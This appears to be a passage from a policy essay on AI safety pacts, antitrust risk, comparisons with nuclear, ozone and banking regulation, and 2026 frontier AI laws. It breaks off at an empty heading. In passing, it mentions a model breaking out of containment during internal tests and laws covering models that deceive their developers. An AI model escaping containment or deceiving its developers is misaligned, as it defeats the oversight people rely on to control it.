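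Companies can also use cooperation on safety to avoid improving it. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused the large American carmakers of using a joint programme on pollution controls to delay those controls. The companies settled without a trial. If AI developers promised one another not to go beyond an agreed level of safety, they would remove the competition on safety that Amodei's race to the top depends on.

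Sharing safety findings is much less risky. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said in a joint policy statement that antitrust law should not stop companies from sharing cyber threat information in a properly designed way. Such information is usually technical and reveals little to rivals about prices or business plans. The statement was not about AI, but a developer that warns others about a way around its safeguards is doing something very similar.

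So people who say safety cooperation is already legal may have a different kind of cooperation in mind from those who ask for legal protection. Amodei wrote in September that some forms of coordination would be "legally challenging" and would need government support. In *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts*, Seul, Kully and Serafino (2026) treat such agreements as a legal risk that companies can reduce. The table's ranking is rough, and a court could disagree with it.

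| Agreement between rivals | Effect on competition | Likely legal risk |
|---|---|---|
| Warn each other about security flaws | Very little | Low |
| Develop a common safety test | Little, if each company decides how to use the results | Fairly low |
| Release no model that fails the test | Keeps some products off the market | Higher |
| Train no larger model before an agreed date | Stops the companies competing on speed and quality | High |

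The Accord's meetings on standards belong mostly in the first two rows, while the agreements that would do most to slow a race are in the last two. An exemption from antitrust law generally has to come from Congress, so a president's signature does not make such an agreement legal. Companies can ask the Justice Department whether it would sue over a plan, but customers and competitors can still sue even if the answer is favourable.

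Antitrust law also makes it risky for developers to make the promises that could solve an assurance game. A public offer to slow down if others do could look like an invitation to form a cartel. A developer takes less legal risk if it decides alone, announces what it has done and lets its rivals draw their own conclusions.

A speed limit set by law avoids most of this problem, since companies that obey the same law have not made an agreement with one another. Congress could instead exempt safety agreements, as Friedman suggests, and let the companies choose the terms. That would be quicker to adapt, but the companies would also decide how much competition the public should give up for safety, and they have an obvious interest in that decision. Requiring a public official to approve each agreement would be safer, but it would take much of the expertise and staff of a regulator.

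### What a company's word is worth

By November 30 Amodei had concluded that voluntary steps were not enough. According to Diario TI, he argued that even one company could endanger the public by failing to comply, so compliance should be compulsory, as it is in aviation and medicine. In a passage that thezvi quotes, he wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". He proposed a federal law with five elements, including mandatory testing and limits on speed.

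These statements match the collective action argument closely, but Amodei had a great deal at stake, and even a sincere executive may find it easy to believe in rules that suit his company. Anthropic had raised $81 billion in its stock market debut eleven days earlier. In September, Karpf (2026) pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei's company was winning the race he wanted to slow. The American Conservative accused him of proposing a cartel that would protect large companies from new ones.

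A company's request for common rules is weak evidence of why it wants them. Suppose a company that feels trapped in a dangerous race has an 80 percent chance of asking for such rules, and a company that only wants protection from competitors has a 60 percent chance. An observer who starts out thinking the two explanations equally likely should raise the probability of the first from 50 to only 57 percent after hearing the request. The 80 and 60 percent figures are invented, but the change will be small whenever both kinds of company are about equally likely to ask.

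The terms of the law a company asks for can be better evidence of its motives than the request itself. A company that wanted a law mainly for its own protection would probably want it to override stricter state laws and shield firms that comply from lawsuits. In passages that thezvi quotes, Amodei instead wrote that states should be free to go further in most areas, and that obeying the new rules should not protect AI companies from liability. This is some evidence of his sincerity, though opposing a legal shield in an essay is easier than opposing it in Congress.

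His position on a full stop supports the argument less. He calls a stop both infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. That concern would disappear if every developer and country joined. But he also thinks that AI will bring great benefits and that people can build it safely, and those reasons would remain. thezvi wants him to say plainly whether he would support an indefinite pause that included everyone. If he would not, then Anthropic keeps going partly because of competition and partly because its leaders think the technology is worth building, and a common rule that only removed pressure from rivals would not make them stop.

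## Binding rules in other industries and in current AI law

Common rules have long governed nuclear power, the making of chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and international banking. In each case, a careless company or country could save money while others carried much of the risk. The ozone treaty is famous because it worked and the banking rules because they failed, so the three cases aren't a random sample. They are better evidence of what makes a rule work than of how often rules work.

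### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. It released little radiation, and insurers eventually paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, but the accident turned the public against every company that owned a reactor. The political scientist Joseph Rees called his history of what followed *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), because one badly run plant could now bring down the rest.

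A meltdown worse than the one at Three Mile Island in March 1979 could harm people across a region, and no utility could afford to compensate them all. A utility that skimped on training therefore kept all the savings but bore only part of the risk. By the end of 1979, the utilities had set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another. Its teams, which include staff from other utilities, visit each plant about every two years and grade it from 1 to 5. INPO keeps the grades from the public, but chief executives hear them in front of their peers, and the industry's mutual insurer considers them when setting premiums.

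INPO also had the backing of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the government agency that licenses each reactor and can close it. According to Rees, INPO had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without much effect. In March 1987 the NRC shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then told the owner's directors that their managers were at fault, and the top executives left. Peer pressure worked on this company only after the regulator had stopped the plant from earning money.

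In 1980 a typical American reactor had roughly seven unplanned automatic shutdowns a year, and by the early 1990s it had fewer than two. According to the US Energy Information Administration, reactors produced 56 percent of their maximum possible output in 1980 and 88 percent in 2000. Nobody can say how much of this improvement INPO caused, because the NRC tightened its rules and operators gained experience over the same period. The figures also measure everyday reliability rather than the risk of meltdowns, which are too rare for a count to show whether they have declined.

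Much of what INPO asked for paid for itself, because a reactor that shuts down unexpectedly earns nothing. Most utilities also had a monopoly in their own area, so a careful one did not lose customers to a careless one. Frontier developers have fewer of these advantages. A precaution against a rare catastrophe may not make a model more useful, and an inspector from a rival company would learn trade secrets. The commission on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill raised a similar concern about trade secrets when it considered a body like INPO for oil companies.

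Some nuclear plants later faced competition, when their owners sold them to companies that traded in open electricity markets. Catherine Hausman, in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (2014), found no evidence that these plants became less safe, and safety improved on a few measures. Her result is evidence against the idea that competition always reduces safety, although the new owners competed under a regulator that could close their plants.

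The nuclear industry also shares the cost of accidents. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) explains that the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps what the industry owes at the insurance available to it. Since 1975 that insurance has included a payment from every reactor's owner after a large accident at any plant. In 2024 each site carried $500 million of insurance and each reactor's owner could owe up to about $166 million more, for a total of roughly $16 billion. Japan's government estimated in 2016 that the Fukushima disaster would cost 21.5 trillion yen, or about $190 billion, which is more than ten times what the American pool would have covered.

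Japan had a nuclear regulator before the 2011 disaster, but Juraku and Sugawara, cited by Kierans and colleagues, found that the country's system encouraged "strategic overlooking" of awkward facts while everyone followed the formal procedures. A law that only requires AI developers to submit documents could have the same effect.

### Trade limits and the ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once common in refrigerators and spray cans, destroy the ozone that shields people from ultraviolet light. The harm, including more skin cancer, reaches every country. A country that gave up CFCs paid the whole cost of doing so but shared the benefit with the world, while a country that kept using them could sell cheaper refrigerators.

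The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limited CFCs, and later amendments phased them out. It also barred members from trading in the chemicals with countries that stayed outside. The economist Scott Barrett argued in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) that the trade limits changed what each country stood to gain. Suppose a country gains 6 by staying out but loses 0.5 of trade for every country that has joined. It is 4 better off outside when four countries have joined, but 4 worse off when 20 have. Once more than 12 have joined, the rest do better by joining too, so the trade limits turn a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. From 1990 a fund also paid the extra costs of poorer countries.

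Every member of the United Nations joined the Montreal Protocol, and they have phased out about 99 percent of the chemicals it controls. A 2022 scientific assessment for the UN projected that the ozone layer over most of the world would return to its 1980 level by around 2040. It is hard to tell how much the treaty's limits on trade with non-members contributed, because so many countries joined that few ever faced them. But the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases had no such limits, and Canada withdrew without penalty in 2011 when it was about to miss its target.

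The ozone problem was also easier than most. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that cutting CFCs would cost the country $21 billion and bring it about $1.4 trillion in benefits if it acted alone, or $3.6 trillion if others joined. The United States was therefore like the developer in the earlier example that would pay for the precaution on its own.

Violations of the CFC ban could also be detected. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising since about 2012, although official production was close to zero. Later measurements traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell. Air monitoring can't detect what the chips in a data centre are computing. Chemical companies could also sell substitutes that cooled a refrigerator just as well, whereas a developer barred from building a more capable model has nothing equally profitable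 to sell instead.

### Bank capital before 2008

When a large bank fails, other banks, borrowers and taxpayers share the losses. A bank with less capital, the owners' money that absorbs losses first, can usually earn more for each dollar the owners put in. A bank therefore gains by being less cautious than its competitors, and a government may attract business by allowing this.

In 1988 the Basel Committee, a group of central bankers and supervisors, agreed that international banks should hold capital worth at least 8 percent of their risk-adjusted assets. The committee can't make law, but other countries had a reason to accept common terms because American and British supervisors had already agreed on a joint standard and foreign banks needed access to New York and London. Patricia Jackson and colleagues reported in a 1999 review for the committee that the average capital ratio at major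 banks rose from 9.3 percent in 1988 to 11.2 percent in 1996.

The banks improved on the official measure, but it became a less accurate guide to the danger. The rules counted ordinary mortgages at half their value, so $100 of them required $4 of capital. In the United States from 2001, and later under the second Basel agreement, securities made from mortgages counted at only a fifth of their value if they had a top credit rating, so $100 of them required $1.60. A bank could swap its mortgages for securities backed by very similar mortgages and need 60 percent less capital. The firms that created the securities paid the agencies that rated them.

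The second agreement also let large banks estimate some of their risks with their own models. In June 2007 the British regulator approved the models of Northern Rock, a mortgage lender, which then announced a higher dividend because it would need less capital. In September its customers queued to withdraw their savings. The immediate cause was a loss of short-term funding, a risk the capital rules barely covered. *The Dog and the Frisbee* (Haldane and Madouros, 2012) found that a simple ratio of capital to total assets predicted failure among about 100 large banks better than the risk-adjusted ratio did.

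A bad common rule can be worse than a bad decision by one bank, because it gives every bank the same reason to buy the same assets. Similarly, AI developers that all relied on one flawed test could all miss the same dangers. Bank supervisors had decades of data on unpaid loans and could count capital in dollars, but there is no agreed unit for measuring how dangerous an AI model is. A developer that must pass a test may therefore find it easier to train the model for the test than to remove the danger.

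### Ostrom's conditions

Elinor Ostrom described a coastal fishery at Alanya in Turkey, where fishers used to fight over the best spots. They now draw lots for spots each September and move along by one every day, so everyone gets a turn at the good ones. Checking takes almost no effort, because anyone who takes a good spot out of turn will meet the fisher assigned to it that day. The fishers run the system themselves, although local officials recognise it.

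In *Governing the Commons*, Ostrom named eight conditions that long-lasting arrangements for managing shared resources tended to meet. Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010) reviewed 91 later studies and found that the evidence supported these conditions well.

| Condition | Do frontier developers meet it? |
|---|---|
| Everyone knows who may use the resource | Partly. A few companies lead, but newcomers can catch up and strangers can copy published models |
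| The rules suit local conditions | Partly. Developers share some practices, but nobody knows which tests would predict a disaster |
| Users help to make the rules | Yes. The companies write their own safety policies |
| Users can see who is complying | Only a little, through the first outside evaluators |
| Penalties start small and grow | No. The companies cannot fine one another |
| Disputes are cheap to settle | No |
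| The government lets users organise | Doubtful, because of antitrust law |
| Small groups fit into larger ones | Barely. State, national and international efforts have few links |

Most of the conditions that AI developers fail to meet are ones that deter cheating. The chemical industry shows what can happen without them. After a gas leak at Bhopal in India killed thousands of people in 1984, American chemical companies adopted a safety and environmental code called Responsible Care, at first with no outside inspection and no real threat of expulsion. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), by Andrew King and Michael Lenox, found that members cut their pollution more slowly than companies that had not joined. INPO, the nuclear power industry's self-regulatory body, did much better with inspectors, escalating pressure on members and a regulator to fall back on.

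### AI rules in December 2026

The European Union and three American states have passed laws on frontier AI, all of which use the amount of computation in training as a rough sign of danger. Under the EU's AI Act, as Kierans and colleagues explain, a model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations counts as a "systemic risk" unless its developer can show otherwise, even if no particular use of it is dangerous. The states set the threshold ten times higher. Their laws are very similar, according to DLA Piper (2026), except that only Illinois requires independent audits. New York's amended RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to a law firm's article that Mondaq republished in April, and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* gives the same date for Illinois's law.

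The United States has no federal law of this kind. Anthropic confirmed on October 16 that it was circulating a draft bill, as The Straits Times reported in *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. Amodei outlined five further measures on November 30. The size limits for Anthropic's draft in the table come from the company's June policy framework, which Baker Botts summarises in *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

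| Rule | Whom does it bind? | What must they show? | Who checks? | Can anyone stop or slow a model? | Penalty | Date of effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers of models with systemic risk | Testing, risk reduction, security and reports of serious incidents | The European Commission's AI Office | Yes, the Commission can restrict or withdraw it | Up to 3% of world turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
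| California SB 53 | Developers above 10<sup>26</sup> operations, with most duties only above $500 million in revenue | A published safety framework, release reports, incident reports and summaries of risks from internal use | State officials, without audits | No | Up to $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Much as in California | Much as in California, with incident reports within 72 hours | An office in the state's financial regulator | No | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for repeats | January 2027 |
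| Illinois SB 315 | Much as in California | Much as in New York, plus a yearly audit | Independent auditors and state officials | No | Fines, higher for repeats | January 2027, audits from January 2028 |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Developers of very large models with over $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research a year | Tests, safety plans, public reports and incident reports | Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department | Yes, a federal judge can halt it | Open to negotiation | Draft only |
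| Amodei's five measures | All frontier developers | Risk assessments before training and internal use, and test results | Officials or licensed testers, and evaluators inside the company | Yes, by blocking, waiting periods and limits on capability | Not yet proposed | Outline only |

### Rules that produce information

The state laws mainly address missing information. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes SB 53 as a response to the dilemma that acting early may lock in bad policy while waiting may leave people exposed. California therefore lets developers design their own safety practices, but makes them publish the evidence and gives officials some means to check it.

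A developer must follow the framework it publishes, but it also writes the framework. A developer that promises ten named tests and runs nine has broken the law, but a violation is much harder to prove if it promised only "appropriate testing". This gives cautious developers a reason to keep their promises vague. thezvi points out that Anthropic wrote a separate document to comply with SB 53, alongside its own Responsible Scaling Policy. Banks had a similar freedom before 2008, when they measured their own risks.

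Audits could help, and Illinois is the first state to require them, but Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) note in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that the developer hires the auditor. Anthropic's draft bill would also let companies pay their evaluators directly if the fee does not depend on the findings, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*. An evaluator may still go easy on a client that can hire someone else next year. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, acknowledged this problem in a statement that thezvi reproduces, and said the company was looking for ways to prevent "evaluator shopping".

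Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat chose and paid their own pollution auditors, who often passed plants that broke the limits. In an experiment reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Esther Duflo and colleagues arranged for a randomly chosen group of factories to be assigned auditors at random, who were paid from a central fund and had their readings spot-checked. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to pass a plant that was over the limit, and the plants polluted less. A state could assign AI auditors in the same way, although it would have far fewer qualified people to choose from.

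The laws may also miss the incidents officials would learn most from. Illinois requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, or 24 if it threatens lives, according to the Illinois Senate GOP's *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026). But California's definition of such an incident mostly requires an injury, a death or a catastrophe, defined as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. thezvi argues that the Hugging Face break-in shows this bar is too high. California makes an exception for a model that deceives its developer in a way that makes catastrophe more likely, so a lawyer might have argued that its law covered the break-in. Anthropic's draft would settle the question by requiring a report whenever a model breaks containment and gets into outside systems.

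In Fudenberg and Koh's model, openness restrains a race when each firm can see its rival's progress. The state laws give firms little of this information. Developers publish reports when they release a model, but they send their summaries of risks from internal use to state officials, and they may remove trade secrets from what they publish. A developer could be months ahead in private without its competitors learning of it from these documents.

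### The price of breaking a rule

For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, California's maximum fine of $1 million is about ten minutes' revenue, and the EU's maximum of 3 percent is about 11 days'.

Each of the five developers in the earlier example gained $6 million by breaking its promise to take the precaution. Neither a $1 million fine nor New York's $3 million fine for a repeat violation would change that decision. A developer with $1 billion in turnover could owe the EU up to $30 million, which would outweigh the gain if the chance of paying the full fine were above 20 percent. State fines may still deter a company that worries more about bad publicity than about the money.

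All of these fines punish a developer for failing to follow a procedure, whether or not anyone gets hurt. A developer that complied fully and then caused a disaster would owe no fine. None of the AI laws in the table creates a shared pool like the nuclear industry's or requires developers to insure against catastrophe, so the courts still decide what, if anything, a developer pays for the harm itself.

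The laws could raise that price indirectly. Kierans and colleagues argue that even voluntary safety standards already have some legal force in the United States, because courts ask what a reasonable company would have done. They cite a 1932 case about tugboats without working radio receivers. The court found the tugs' owner at fault even though few owners provided radios, because a radio cost little compared with the cargo it could have saved. Published frameworks and audit reports would give an injured person's lawyer a list of precautions that other developers took, but this helps only victims who can find out which developer harmed them.

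### Who may stop a model

Under its AI Act, the EU can order a developer based anywhere to withdraw a dangerous model from the EU market. This power resembles the trade limits in the Montreal Protocol, since a company that ignores the rule loses access to some 450 million people. But the Act mostly covers models that a company puts on the market, so this power would not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, which happened during internal tests.

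None of the three states can halt a model. In 2025, New York's legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act that would have barred developers from releasing a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor and legislature then removed the ban when they replaced much of the text with California's approach.

The federal government has blocked access to AI models without an AI-specific law. According to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*, it used export controls on June 12, 2026 to make Anthropic suspend access to two models, then lifted the restrictions on June 30. thezvi calls this use of export controls ad hoc and damaging to America's reputation as a supplier, and would prefer a formal procedure.

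Anthropic's draft would let the Commerce Department ask a federal judge in Washington to halt a model, including one that its developer uses only internally. The department would have to show a foreseeable and imminent danger of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or severe injury to more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a cyberattack, a biological weapon or a model that had escaped its developer's control. Business Today reports that the draft would stop every other federal agency from halting a model on its own, although Cimino says it would leave export controls and other national security powers in place.

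Much would depend on how a judge read the word "imminent". Suppose an evaluator finds a 2 percent chance that a model will cause a $1 trillion disaster. The expected loss is $20 billion, far above the limit, but a judge might decide that a disaster with a 2 percent chance of happening is not imminent. The NRC closed Peach Bottom because its operators were asleep, and didn't first have to prove that a meltdown was imminent.

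Cimino replies that the power to halt a model could be abused. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI gives the same reason more bluntly in comments that thezvi quotes in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*. He considers the draft weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a House bill from the summer that includes an emergency shutdown power and broad authority to write new rules. But he says those provisions are the easiest for a president to use against a company he dislikes. This fear is reasonable for a company that has already had its models suspended, though it also suits the company's interests.

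Amodei's November outline goes further than his company's October draft. According to Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, the outline would let the government block training and internal use as well as sales whenever a model poses "an unacceptable risk to the public". Officials would have to follow a defined administrative process, but the outline does not set a $1 billion threshold. The draft would override state rules on disclosure, audits and incident reports, while Amodei now wants any federal law to be mainly a minimum that states can exceed.

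### Limits on speed

No law in the table limits how fast a developer may advance. A power to block dangerous models somewhat reduces the incentive to rush, because finishing first is worth less if the developer can't sell the model. But a developer whose model isn't blocked still gets the full advantage of finishing early.

Amodei's last two measures deal with speed directly. One is the waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a developer may use a much more capable model to help build the next. Suppose one developer needs 120 days to build each generation and its rival needs 150. With a 75-day wait after every generation, their cycles last 195 and 225 days. Progress slows for both, and the faster developer's advantage shrinks from 25 percent to about 15 percent. But it still finishes each generation 30 days sooner, so it has a reason to hurry.

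The other measure would let regulators block training or deployment above certain capability levels until the developer has matching safeguards, as La Nación reports in *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*. This could remove more of the reward for getting ahead. A developer that reached a threshold a month early but needed six more months to finish its safeguards would gain nothing from that lead, and would do better to move staff from capability to safety. Companies would then race to satisfy the regulator, which is an improvement only if the required safeguards work. Banks competed to meet capital standards at the lowest cost, and AI developers might do the same with safeguards.

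Neither measure is in Anthropic's draft. In June, Amodei proposed in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that outside testers examine four dangers, including AI that automates research and so speeds up the other three. The draft lists those three as grounds for halting a model, but not automated research. Cimino says the pacing ideas are so new that the company is still working out whether and how to turn them into law.

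Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to ban superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. Representative Lori Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act so that it would override only weaker state laws and would require audits and disclosure when AI systems help build their successors, as Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. These requirements would help officials understand the fastest part of the AI race, but would not slow it.

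Democrats take control of Congress in January with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. President Trump has rejected a slowdown, and overriding his veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member voted. A federal speed limit would therefore need either his signature or the support of about 31 more representatives and 11 more senators.

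## The case that regulation would do more harm than good

Even if Congress passed a speed limit, it would be worth having only if it did more good than harm in practice, as Coase argued of rules in general. Critics fear that rules on frontier AI would shield the largest developers from competition, delay benefits worth more than the harm prevented, or let China take the lead. Others think most of the danger lies in how people use AI, so rules on building it regulate the wrong activity.

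### Who can afford the rules

Regulatory capture happens when regulation comes to serve the firms it covers, for instance by shutting out smaller rivals. This can happen without bribery because many of the costs of obeying a rule are fixed, and a large company may easily afford an expense that would ruin a small one.

The American Conservative reports that Anthropic has hired the consulting firm Accenture as an outside evaluator for $1 billion over five years, or $200 million a year. That is about 0.3 percent of Anthropic's revenue, which was running at $65 billion a year in August (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*). For a developer with revenue of $500 million, the same fee would be 40 percent of revenue. A developer that size would pay less for a smaller job, but probably not 130 times less, which is what it would take to keep the fee at 0.3 percent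 of its revenue.

David Sacks, a venture capitalist and President Trump's former AI czar, accuses Amodei of using fear to win rules that only Anthropic could easily follow. His phrase "DMV for AI" refers to the state motor vehicle offices, which are notorious for their queues. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson said that companies seeking both regulations and an antitrust exemption want "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge". He was giving his personal opinion, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Fudenberg and Koh also cite warnings from the investor Ben Horowitz and the writer Cory Doctorow that government intervention could mainly protect the companies already in the market.

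Opponents of regulation have some historical evidence on their side. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), a partisan opinion piece, notes that the Civil Aeronautics Board, which once licensed American airlines, did not approve a single new major carrier in 40 years. Europe's data protection law, which took effect in 2018 with few exemptions for small firms, is a closer parallel. Garrett Johnson and colleagues found that websites soon used 15 percent fewer outside technology suppliers, and that the market for those suppliers became 17 percent more concentrated. Rebecca Janssen and colleagues estimated that the law drove about a third of the apps out of Google's store and halved the number of new ones. Some of the apps that left had probably been misusing people's data, so not all of these exits were a loss.

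A regulator can also come to depend on the companies it oversees. R Street Institute's *The political economy of artificial intelligence* argues that lawmakers who lack expertise turn to the firms they want to regulate. In June Amodei proposed modelling AI regulation on the Federal Aviation Administration. But the agency had left much of the safety certification of the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing's own employees before two of the planes crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

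### Bootleggers and Baptists

In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle described how a rule can attract both sincere and self-interested supporters. His example was the laws that closed liquor shops on Sundays in the American South. Baptists supported these laws on moral grounds, which gave politicians a respectable reason to pass them. Bootleggers, who sold liquor illegally, gained because their legal competitors were shut for the day, and they did not have to coordinate with the Baptists.

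Yandle's theory is more useful for judging the form of a rule than whether the danger is real. In 1977 Congress in effect required every new coal power station to install scrubbers, which remove sulphur from smoke, even if it burned low-sulphur coal. Environmentalists backed the rule because they wanted cleaner air, and mining interests in the eastern states backed it to protect their high-sulphur coal from competition with cleaner western coal. The sulphur was a real hazard, but a limit on emissions could have controlled it more cheaply.

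Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) applies the idea to Amodei and says that in his case "the preacher and the bootlegger are one and the same". Anthropic agreed to admit outside evaluators, then asked governments to require the same of its rivals. Such a requirement would give Anthropic an advantage, because its rivals would have to take on a burden it already bears.

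But a sincere company facing a collective action problem would do the same. Goble (2026) makes the general point in *AI Guardrails Aren't Just About Safety. They're About Who Gets to Decide* that "a real danger and a commercial advantage can coexist". The critics have interests too. Horowitz's firm invests in AI start-ups, and Aidan Gomez, who accused Silicon Valley's incumbents of trying to shape the rules, runs Cohere, a smaller competitor.

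Companies can also capture a government to prevent rules. Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) studied how large AI companies influence regulation and found that the most common justifications were that regulation stifles innovation and creates red tape, and that the national interest is at stake. Doctorow worries about capture too, but draws a different lesson than Sacks does. On his blog, Pluralistic, he criticises economists who call capture inevitable and conclude that governments should abolish regulation. He would rather stop companies from becoming more powerful than the state.

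### What a size threshold fixes

The simplest reply to the objection about fixed costs is to exempt small developers, as the state laws and Anthropic's draft bill do. Kahn quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic tries to write proposals that slow frontier companies and give smaller ones an advantage. In the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* (2026), the technology adviser Eric Miller worries that a start-up with ten employees could not handle complex rules. Under a well-drawn threshold, that start-up would have to do almost nothing to comply.

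A threshold helps a small company less once it starts to grow. If passing $500 million in revenue brought $50 million a year in new costs, a developer that grew from $490 million to $510 million would gain $20 million in revenue but take on $50 million in costs. It would therefore have a reason to stay small or sell itself to a larger company. Lawmakers could avoid this by phasing in the duties, but they would still have to resist the largest developers' advice on what the duties should be. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video start-up, complains in a passage quoted by Freedom Bunker that rules aimed only at companies with armies of lawyers let those companies write the rules.

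Thresholds also don't resolve how regulation should treat open models, whose weights anyone can download. *The Fight Over Open Source AI* (Horowitz, Jaffee and Puccini, 2026) presents these models as critical for security, innovation and competition. If a law made developers control every later use of a model, even a rich company could not comply once it had published the weights. Blocking open release may be right for a model that could help someone make a virus, but it would also remove a competitor to Anthropic and OpenAI.

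Kahn answers Sacks by pointing out that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants, even though all of them have to follow food safety rules. The comparison is a little generous, since opening a restaurant doesn't require billions of dollars of computing power. That expense already keeps most companies out of frontier AI, which suggests audits would add little to the barrier. Ferguson, however, thinks the cost of building a competitive model is falling, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026). If he is right, compliance will become a larger part of the cost of entry.

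Sacks would prefer that the leading companies slow down voluntarily. In a post reproduced in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026), he told Amodei and Altman that they had a duopoly at the frontier and needed nobody's permission to slow down. But according to the other Townhall article, the best open models are only about four months behind the best closed ones. If that is correct, two companies that stopped for a year would no longer be at the frontier. The case for voluntary restraint therefore depends on the leaders being far ahead, which conflicts with the fear that regulation will crush competitors close behind them.

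Data on new companies could settle much of the dispute. If developers keep entering the market in states with frontier laws, and keep growing past the thresholds, fixed costs are not doing much damage. A rise in mergers just below a threshold would support the critics. Even then, the public would have to weigh the loss of competition against the danger of a catastrophe. In the models by Gan and by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, fewer developers meant less risk, so a captured rule could make a catastrophe less likely while raising prices and giving a few companies more power.

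### Benefits that developers cannot keep

AI developers create benefits for others as well as the harms that the collective action argument focuses on. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators kept about 2.2 percent of the value of their innovations between 1948 and 2001. Customers received most of the rest, largely through lower prices. If AI follows the same pattern, a model that earns its developer $10 billion more than a normal return is worth about $450 billion to society, and about $440 billion of that is a positive externality.

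A developer that ignores those benefits may build AI too slowly, even while it takes too little care. Nicholas Bloom, Mark Schankerman and John Van Reenen found in 2013 that the return to society from American companies' research was at least twice the return to the companies. On this evidence, a government that counted every externality might want to subsidise AI. The losses from delay are also easy to overlook, because patients who die before AI helps to find a cure won't know which rule delayed it.

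However, Nordhaus's estimate is an average over past innovations, few of which put the whole population at risk, so it can't be used to judge whether the next month of faster progress is worth its danger. Most of the benefits would also still arrive, only later. According to Kahn, Amodei himself told his critics that AI companies "haven't yet delivered on our big promises to benefit the world", though this is little evidence of how much people would lose from a future delay.

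The economist Charles Jones weighed AI's benefits against its risks in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024). In his simplest model, AI makes consumption grow by 10 percent a year but brings a constant yearly risk of human extinction. Society can stop using AI at any time, which ends both the growth and the risk. Jones assumed that a year of life is worth six times what a person consumes in a year.

With an extinction risk of 1 percent a year, another year of AI costs each person 1 percent of something worth six years' consumption, or 6 percent of a year's consumption. It brings a gain of 10 percent, so society should continue. But as people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more. They should stop when a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, because 1 percent of that equals the 10 percent gain. More generally, if *g* is the growth rate, δ is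 the yearly risk and *v* is the value of a year of life in years of consumption, the stopping point comes when

*v* = *g*/δ.

If doubling someone's consumption always adds the same amount to their wellbeing, *v* rises by 0.1 a year and takes 40 years to go from 6 to 10. By then people consume 55 times as much as at the start, but they had a 33 percent chance of all dying along the way. The answer depends heavily on the assumptions.

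| Yearly risk of extinction | How extra consumption affects wellbeing | When to stop | Consumption by then | Total risk taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Each doubling adds the same amount | After 40 years | 55 times as high | 33% |
| 1% | Each doubling adds half as much as the last | After 4.5 years | 1.6 times as high | 4% |
| 2% | Either | At once | Unchanged | None |

At a risk of 2 percent, the loss from the first year is worth 12 percent of a year's consumption and the gain only 10 percent, so society should never start. Raising the risk from 1 to 2 percent therefore changes the recommendation from 40 years of AI to none, and experts' estimates of the risk differ by much more than that.

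Jones also found that people should accept far more risk if AI lengthens their lives, because extra years of life do not lose value as people get richer in the way that extra consumption does. About 60 million people die each year, so if AI could prevent 1 percent of those deaths, regulation that delayed it by a year would lead to roughly 600,000 more deaths. If we count only the eight billion people now alive, the delay would have to lower the chance of extinction by more than about 1 in 13,000 to prevent more deaths than it caused. Many advocates of pacing think that a year of safety research would lower the chance by much more than that, but a year spent on compliance paperwork might not.

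### When it pays to wait

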